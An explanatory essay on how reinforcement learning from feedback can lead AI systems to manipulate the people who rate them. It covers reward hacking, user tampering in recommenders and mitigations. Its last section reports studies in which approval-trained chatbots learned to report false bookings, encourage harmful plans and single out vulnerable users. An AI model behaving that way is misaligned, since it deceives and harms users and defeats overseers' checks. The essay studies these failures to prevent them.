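# Guarding Against Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning, by AI Systems and by Their Designers

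## How reinforcement learning uses feedback, and what counts as manipulation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. After many attempts, it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The thermostat's score depends on a physical temperature, but the score of a chatbot such as ChatGPT often depends on people's opinions of its answers, which the answers themselves can influence.

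Both the system and its designer can therefore be sources of manipulation. The system can learn to influence the people who score it. The designer, meaning the person or organisation that chooses the scores, data and instructions, can use those choices to steer the system and, through it, the public.

### The training loop

Developers build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text, fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and then applying reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this last stage. Staff give the model a prompt, the model writes responses, each response gets a rating, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Then the cycle repeats. Researchers call the trained system a *policy*, because it amounts to a rule that turns an input into an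 output, and they call the number that training is meant to increase the *reward signal*.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human ratings or from a model of them. People cannot read every response that training generates, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which outputs people prefer. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard method, which fits scores to these choices with a Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000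 for the reinforcement learning that came next.

Reward alone makes a poor target, because a policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. The usual objective, in the notation of *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), is to find the policy π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's output, and r(x, y) is the reward for that output. "Expected" means averaged over many prompts and outputs. The reference policy, π_ref, is a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over outputs from the new policy, of the logarithm of each output's new probability minus the logarithm of its old one. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and large when the new policy favours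 outputs that the old one almost never produced. The designer sets β, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, the starting model gives a candid reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the flattering reply earns one point more. With β at 1, the optimal policy flatters 23% of the time. With β at 0.2, it flatters 94% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest among the outputs the starting model could already produce.

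The penalty slows good and bad changes alike, and contains no term for honesty. If the starting model in the example had flattered half the time, a β of 1 would have left it flattering 73% of the time. Whether the result is acceptable depends mostly on the starting model and the ratings.

### Where the ratings come from

Ratings come from several sources, and both the system in training and its designer can affect each of them. Ratings also reflect the tastes and errors of raters and users.

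| Source of the rating | What the system's outputs can do | What the designer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human raters | Look better than they are | Who rates, and under what instructions |
| Reward model | Land where its predictions are wrong | The comparisons it learns from |
| AI judge | Contain text that sways the judge | The choice of judge and its written criteria |
| Ordinary users | Please, flatter or pressure them | Which reactions count, and how heavily |
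| Automatic checks | Pass through a loophole | The check itself |

When an AI judge supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). User feedback includes both deliberate signals, such as a thumbs up, and behaviour. Lambert mentions regenerating an answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. Large developers combine these sources. OpenAI says it rewards correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (its published statement of how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting behaviour.

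Unlike other kinds of feedback, automatic checks involve no judge that could be persuaded. A program tests whether a mathematical answer is right, and the policy earns reward only if it is. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* presents this as an attempt to prevent *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward through a flaw in the reward signal without doing what the designer intended. It works where a program can recognise success, but no program can yet determine whether personal advice was wise.

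Lambert gives an example of reward hacking in which some reward models, through accidents of their training, give higher scores to text that contains certain rare words or word fragments. A policy trained against such a model learns to repeat them. In a subtler version, the policy learns to write long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A reward-hacking policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score was never quite the right measure.

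Bai and colleagues measured this gap in a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and used the other as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert considers some over-optimisation of this kind unavoidable in RLHF because a learned model of preferences is always an approximation.

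*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses *feedback tampering*, a form of reward hacking in which a system influences a user into giving feedback that raises the system's reward without making the user better off. Deciding which cases of influence count as feedback tampering requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

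### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation can be defined as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines *rational persuasion*, by contrast, as persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It describes a manipulative output as one that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

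*Deception* means causing false beliefs, and most of these researchers treat it as a special case of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give the example of someone who gets a partner to clean the house by lying that the partner's mother is about to visit. But manipulation does not require lying. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell the friend about real recent crashes.

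*Coercion* changes a person's options but leaves their ability to reason intact. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint, for example, has reasoned correctly. *Nudging* changes the setting in which a person chooses, such as a default or the order of a menu, without removing any option. Only some nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label is not, because it helps people think, but find it plausible that placing healthy food at eye level is, because it relies on a bias that shoppers do not notice. They add that the good a manipulative nudge does may still justify it.

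The main dispute is whether manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), objects that people ordinarily call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, though their targets can easily notice them. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of a subscription made deliberately tiring to cancel, whose victims know exactly what is happening. Klenk also objects to the secrecy test on moral grounds, because it lets people reply that users should learn to spot manipulation and takes attention off whoever is doing it. These objections seem strong enough to leave secrecy out of the definition, while keeping it as a common sign of manipulation.

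Even if the definition of manipulation doesn't require secrecy, its boundary is still unclear. Noggle observes that few people would call graphic warnings about smoking manipulative, though they work on the emotions and may tell the viewer nothing new. Real conversations also mix methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session, so it makes more sense to ask which tactics a chatbot used than whether a whole conversation was manipulative.

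### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

These definitions come from cases in which one person tries to influence another. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues propose four features on which accounts of manipulation differ.

A system has an *incentive* to influence a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. For example, if a video service rewards its recommender for viewing time, the recommender has an incentive to draw people into long series that they keep watching because of the hours they have already spent. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have had too little training to find it.

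*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues lean towards requiring covertness for manipulation, unlike Noggle and Klenk. It is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

*Harm* means that the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so judging it requires a comparison. People's opinions change without any AI, and a good news service changes them for the better. For a recommender, the alternative could be a feed in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and the verdict can depend on which one is chosen. Counting all deliberate influence as manipulation does not avoid the problem, because the definition would then include systems meant to change what people believe, such as one Carroll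 and colleagues mention that picks mathematics exercises for students.

*Intent* is the hardest feature to apply. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative sentence that a system produces once while trying out random outputs. One of the tests they review, by Ashton, requires that the system had an alternative, can observe the result, foresaw that the action would cause the result, and benefits from the result.

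Foresight is hard to test for because an investigator would need to know what the system predicts and what it is trying to achieve, and a language model has no separate component that records either. Its internal concepts may also differ from human ones, so an investigator might not recognise a plan to change someone's mind. To get partly around this, Carroll and colleagues suggest a behavioural test, in which investigators change the effect that the system's actions have on people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. They state explicitly that talk of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

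*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims and the foreseeable effects as possible legal substitutes for intention, but notes that finding a substitute becomes harder when a system acts independently of its designer. In reinforcement learning, there may be no intention behind the behavior. If flattering replies happen to earn better ratings, the updates make them more frequent without anyone having to plan it.

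Klenk's own proposal fits this situation better. Under the *indifference* criterion, an influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and its means were not chosen to show people good reasons. Klenk's example is software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that produces the most sales. That version may contain manipulative tricks that the site's owner never asked for. Training on approval selects outputs in much the same way. The criterion is broad, and Klenk accepts that it covers any recommender system set up only to hold people's attention.

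El-Sayed and colleagues draw a distinction that underlies the dispute about harm. *Process harm* is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or ability to think, whatever happens next. *Outcome harm* is harm that results from influencing someone. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, as when an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation can also cause process harm while improving the outcome. Noggle imagines a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman returning to an abusive partner. She is better off, but it would still have been preferable to help her without manipulation.

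Process harm and outcome harm need different evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, look for process harm by counting manipulative tactics in a model's outputs. As a stand-in for outcome harm, they measure whether people's beliefs or behaviour change after a conversation, which requires human participants.

### Two directions of influence

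A system can influence the people who rate it without anyone intending harm. Raters can be conscientious, users can sincerely like the answers they approve, and the developer can want a helpful product. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to ChatGPT is an example. The company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and later concluded that this had probably amplified *sycophancy*, which means agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

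Designers, in turn, exert influence through their choice of reward. Lambert notes that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment that the designer cannot alter. RLHF replaces it with a learned model, which gives the designer much more control over the result. Developers use this control to make models polite and safe. They could also use it to favour a product or a political position, and an insider could use it to train in a *secret loyalty*, an undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests.

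A designer can also cause manipulation without intending to. Klenk describes a customer-service chatbot trained to increase sales, a goal many businesses would consider ordinary. During training, the chatbot may learn to pressure or flatter customers if that sells better than describing the product accurately.

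## Why changing the user can raise a system's reward

A recommender system is software that picks the next post, article or video for someone to see, and its reward usually comes from clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by getting better at predicting users or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Designers normally want only the first.

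The incentive to influence people is one case of a broader *incentive to control* a variable, here the user's preferences or beliefs. Most of the research concerns recommenders, whose reward is simple to write down, but the same reasoning applies to any system, including a chatbot, that learns from the reactions of people it can influence.

### Reading the incentive off a diagram

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues look for these incentives using *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, labelled points called nodes are joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent whatever earns reward, and the other nodes represent other facts about the world.

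For a recommender that maximises clicks, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. Two routes lead from one to the other:

posts shown → clicks

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

A system can get more clicks harmlessly by showing posts that suit the user. It can also get them by changing the user's opinions, which is worrying. For example, if emotional users click more predictably, posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the click rate.

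Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to its utility. The user's later opinions meet this condition. The system would also benefit from being able to choose the user's original opinions, but these don't meet the condition because no post can alter what someone thought before reading it.

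The exact definition uses a counterfactual. U is the total reward, X is the variable in question, and U(X_d) is the reward that would follow if the system kept its usual decision but X took the value that a different decision, d, would have given it. The system has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from the expected value of U for some d. For the recommender, the comparison is between how often a user actually clicks on today's post and how often they would click on it if they held the opinions that some other post would have given them. If the two rates differ, the system can change its reward by changing the user's opinions.

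An incentive can exist only if the diagram contains a chain of arrows, and whether that chain creates one depends on the numbers. The diagram also doesn't measure an incentive's strength, and whoever draws it must already know what causes what.

Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict what the original user would click, then rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Changing the user then no longer raises the reward. But if the prediction model learns from people whom earlier posts have already changed, the training data brings that influence back into the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

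### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a system would learn by itself to raise its reward by changing users' opinions. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

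The simulated recommender shows one user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. It records how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked, but has no direct information about the user's politics. Each user has a hidden probability of clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the others. The other users are a moderate left user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones.

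Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule about polarisation, loosely based on studies of social media. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles tends to rise, to a maximum of 75%. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

The learned policy handled left-wing users in three phases. For about the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with the sides reversed. Centrists, whom the polarisation rule did not affect, got articles that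 matched their original tastes. The policy used the same three phases on left-wing and right-wing users whose starting probabilities had not occurred in training.

The unrewarding middle phase can raise total reward by making the user click more often later. A strong left user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing articles at the starting rate, but on about 11 of 15 once the rate reaches its ceiling.

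A cruder recommender earned a similar reward by picking sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because retraining kept producing the polarising policy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. But the random phase would usually have included a few articles from the opposing side, so some of the cruder recommender's reward probably came from polarisation too.

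The simulation provides little evidence about real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so their result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect where one exists. It doesn't show whether real articles have an effect that strong. They acknowledge that their environment is highly abstracted: it has few sources, and its users' views never change for reasons outside the app. They also avoided deep Q-learning, the neural-network version that large platforms are more likely to use, because it might have settled on a harmless policy even where a manipulative one produced more reward. That was sensible for testing whether the incentive existed, but it means the study doesn't show how often a large commercial system would act on it.

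### When the person keeping score changes

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that one fixed function assigns the rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts, written (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
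- Θ is the set of states of mind the user could be in. Each one, written θ, covers the tastes, beliefs and moods that affect how the user rates things.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability of the next world state and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the action.
- R_θ is the reward function of a user in state of mind θ.

If θ can take only one value, this is an ordinary decision process. If it can take several, the same action can get different ratings at different times, and the designer has to decide which ratings count.

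A three-step example shows how much depends on that decision. A system shows a user three articles, one at a time. The user starts in state θ0, where they value a balanced article at 1 and an outrage article at 0. One outrage article moves them permanently to state θ1, where they value an outrage article at 2 and a balanced one at 0.

| Preferences used to judge | Always balanced | Always outrage |
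|---|---|---|
| Initial (θ0 throughout) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Current (at each article) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Final (after the last article) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come closest to using current preferences, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. By this standard, the best policy is always to show outrage. Its advantage grows with the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system's rewards count. Over n articles, always showing balanced articles earns a reward of n, while always showing outrage earns 2(n − 1). The two are equal at two articles, but at thirty, outrage earns 58 and balance earns 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who have two states of mind and can switch in only one direction. If switching raises the long-run average reward,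 then every optimal policy influences the user when the horizon is long enough.

Judging by the user's final preferences is even worse. Outrage then outscores the alternative 2 to 1 even if the system shows only one article, because the article has already changed the person who rates it. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this case, since raters judge a response after reading it.

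Maximising the user's initial preferences gives the attractive answer here only because the user started in θ0. If a user arrives in θ1, a system following the same rule would recommend outrage forever, even if the user later changed their mind. Following this rule can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry even though he hates it.

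Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in every one. Some reward influence that the user might well object to. Others are so cautious that they often allow no policy except doing nothing. The most careful of the eight requires that the user, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the policy at least as highly as the system's absence. In the three-step example, a θ0 user cares only about the number of balanced articles and a θ1 user only about the number of outrage articles. Any change to the mix the user would have read without the system is worse for one of them, so the rule forbids it. A designer who finds that too restrictive has to judge which influence is acceptable, and others may dispute that judgement.

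### Looking only one step ahead

If long horizons let a system increase its reward by influencing users, an obvious remedy is to shorten them. A one-step learner, which counts only the reward from the next article, shows a θ0 user balanced articles because they give a reward of 1 and the alternative gives 0. It receives a total reward of 3 over three steps and leaves the user unchanged.

This protection is fragile. If a friend sends the user an outrage article, the user moves to θ1, and the one-step learner shows outrage from then on. Learners also need to experiment, which can move users too. Suppose the system picks an article at random 10% of the time. A θ0 user then has a 5% chance of getting outrage at each step, so after 30 articles about 79% of these users will have moved to θ1, even though no part of the training rewarded the move.

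A system with a short horizon can also miss the reward it loses later by influencing a user. Suppose the second kind of article is clickbait, worth 1.5 to a new user, who then trusts the feed less and values every later article at 0.5. A one-step learner shows clickbait to every new user, though three clickbait articles earn 2.5 in total and three balanced ones earn 3. A three-step learner would show clickbait only as the last article and earn 3.5. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar case, and report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

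Developers can also lengthen the horizon by accident. Krueger and colleagues studied *population-based training*, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner may look only one step ahead, but the selection favours learners that did well over a longer period, including any that happened to make their users more predictable. In their simulated recommender, it produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. A company that trains one-step recommenders and then keeps whichever version had the best engagement over three months may be creating the same selection pressure.

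To counter it, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that none stays in one copy long enough to benefit from the changes it causes. This worked in two very simple test environments but not in the simulated recommender.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, keep the long horizon but penalize the system for changing the user. Using records of what past users saw and chose, the designer trains a model of how preferences change. The designer then uses the model to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and compares the prediction with "safe shifts", meaning changes the designer is prepared to trust. A safe shift could be no change at all, or it could be the *natural* shift,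 the change that would happen if the system recommended items at random.

Training then maximises a weighted sum of three engagement scores for the same recommendations. The scores measure how engaging the items are to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become under random recommendations. A policy that succeeds only by changing people does badly on the last two scores.

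The simulated users in this test made more predictable choices when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender an incentive to push them toward those preferences. The average scores per user were as follows:

| Policy | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
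| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. Even the one-step policy shifted users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty fixed most of this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which is large enough to matter to a business. The high scores for initial and natural preferences show that the penalty works as designed, but they are less impressive than they look because training directly rewarded those scores. Whether real users would be better off depends on whether initial and natural preferences are the right things to protect.

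The three-step example shows why that is doubtful. A random recommender shows outrage half the time, so a "natural" user has a 50% chance of being in θ1 by the second article and a 75% chance by the third. Judged by those preferences, always showing balanced articles scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and always showing outrage scores 0 + 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The natural baseline alone therefore favours outrage. With equal weights on all three scores, balance comes out ahead, 7.75 to 6.5, but only because of the score for initial preferences. With a fourth article, outrage comes out ahead, 10.25 to 9.875. The designer could put more weight on initial preferences, but that would hold people to their old tastes.

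The method also depends on an accurate model of the user. When the researchers trained policies in their learned model instead of on the simulated users, the model put the unpenalised policy's combined score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised policy higher, and the ranking is what a designer would most need to know. But real people are harder to model than simulated ones, and the method has to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers also say they built the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive, which may not happen on every real platform.

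### Removing the credit for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that neither penalises nor rewards the system for changing the user. The designer first marks as *delicate* any part of the world that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. Training then counts only the effects on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate these effects, it replaces the delicate part's real value with the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

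In one simulation, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person and collects the 10 points. An agent trained on a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still blocking the short way, even after a push. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It can adapt to changes in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, but earns nothing by causing them.

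In the three-step example, the path-specific objective holds the user's preferences at whatever they are when the system makes its choice. A θ0 user gets balanced articles, because the later gains from outrage no longer count, while a user who reached θ1 some other way gets outrage. The one-step learner behaves the same way, because preferences are the only thing in this example that carries over from one article to the next. In a richer setting the two differ, and the path-specific objective is more useful because it lets a recommender plan ahead to win users' loyalty through good service without rewarding it for changes to their tastes.

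Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The drift did not stop, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics.

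Influence can therefore remain as a side effect after the incentive has gone. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition that includes them, in which a reward creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes users differently from doing nothing, whether or not the change helps to earn the reward. The broader definition seems better for deciding whether a product is safe, since users whose views have shifted are affected either way. The narrower one helps designers see what a redesigned reward can fix. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove stability, though one bad case can disprove it.

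The calculation also requires a causal model of the user. Beyond a single time step, designers cannot learn from experiments alone how much of an action's effect came from changing the user's preferences. They have to simulate the user or make further assumptions, and if they are wrong about how people change their minds, much of the system's real influence on the user could remain.

### Preferences that change for good reasons

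Penalties and path-specific objectives both compare the user with how that person would be without the system's influence, but there is no agreed way to define this baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from an ideal user who could see all available content and choose freely among it. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but hardly anyone reads a random feed. Natural changes also aren't always good. A person can drift into a conspiracy theory without any help from a recommender, and a system tied to that baseline would have no reason to help them out of it.

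People also change their preferences for reasons they later endorse. If the system in the example recommended jazz instead of outrage articles, a listener who got nothing from the first album might come to love the music and then find the old playlist dull. The rewards would still be 0, 2 and 2, but most people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues made the same point in 2024 with an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user into exercising. A rule based only on rewards and transitions cannot permit the jazz and forbid the outrage, because both are identical in the two cases. Distinguishing them requires information about how the preference changed, such as whether the system gave the person good reasons or bypassed their judgement.

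Krueger and colleagues draw a modestly useful distinction between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences would gain by keeping people away from good arguments that might change their minds. A system with neither incentive leaves people free to be persuaded by what they read. On this point, path-specific objectives have an advantage over a penalty for departing from initial preferences.

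Freezing the user model has a similar drawback. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if someone develops an interest in politics on their own, a recommender rewarded according to an old model of their tastes would keep showing them little about it. They would prefer a model that follows changes the user makes independently and ignores those the recommender caused, but note that nobody yet knows how to separate the two reliably.

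### What studies of real feeds can show

The experiments above all used simulated users, and recent research on real feeds bears on the question only indirectly. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's algorithm favours posts that conflict with users' values. According to *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026), the researchers examined the feeds of 715 American users and found a stronger effect among Democrats. They suggest that replies may be responsible, because people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts.

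This resembles the outrage example but doesn't require the user to change. Suppose a θ0 user who places no value on outrage articles keeps replying to them angrily, and the system earns a point for each reply. A one-step learner would keep showing this user outrage articles even though their preferences had not changed. The finding is therefore good evidence that engagement can be a poor measure of what people value, but not that the algorithm has learned to alter their values. The designer would have to stop counting angry replies as successes, since preventing the system from gaining reward by changing the user's opinions would not fix the problem.

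Research on whether ranked feeds change people's beliefs in the short term has given mixed results. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this research misses another effect. Ranking favors some messages over others, the people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. In a causal influence diagram, this would add a chain from the posts shown, through what people write next, to later clicks. The effect also complicates experiments, because a random group of users given a different ranking for a few weeks would still be choosing among posts that people had written to succeed under the old one.

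A randomised experiment could show that a ranking changes users' beliefs, but not that the system had an incentive to change them, because the change could be a side effect of predicting clicks well. To show that training selected the ranking *because* of this effect, investigators would need the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, between the policy the platform trained and the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect later preferences. They would need data on users and either access to the training process or a simulation of it that they could trust.

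## Chatbots rewarded by their users' approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' approval can raise its reward without changing anyone's preferences, because people already approve of some answers that are bad for them. They may like agreement more than correction, or rate an answer highly before discovering that it was wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this *feedback gaming* and reserves *feedback tampering* for deeper changes in the user, such as a lasting change in preferences. Shortening the horizon does little to prevent feedback gaming, since the answer and its rating can both occur in a single step.

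Developers still have reasons to train on this feedback. It costs almost nothing and comes from the people who use the product.

### Training on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

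They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To report a false success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
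| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, one simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, the tool always failed. Users could not see this and tended to give low ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

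The advice setting comes closest to the incentive in the recommender studies. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling or skipping medication. The simulation gave users who tried it a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings. After training, users were much more likely to try it.

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some cases of risky advice and a tendency to agree about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which is more than three times the size of the Llama model. Some harmful behaviour also carried over between settings. A model trained only on risky advice later reported false bookings.

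Williams and colleagues also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included plans to deceive users for their own good. It rarely stated a harmful aim. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But these results suggest that a developer who searched the reasoning for malicious plans could miss most harmful cases.

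### Singling out vulnerable users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users approved when the model encouraged their harmful plans, and the background notes available to the model described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users disapproved of such encouragement, and their notes described them as independent.

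Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm with those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behavior earns the most reward because each group gets responses it approves of. The way training selects examples can also increase a small group's influence. If the best-rated sixteenth of conversations become positive examples, 2% of users can supply up to 32% of those examples if they give the highest ratings.

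The model learned to target vulnerable users even without being told who was gullible. In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable, and the researchers varied the clues that could identify them. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to encourage harm among people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on how the conversation developed. It then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

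Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. People usually plant backdoors deliberately, but here ordinary training on ratings created one. Paid raters are harder to single out because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer.

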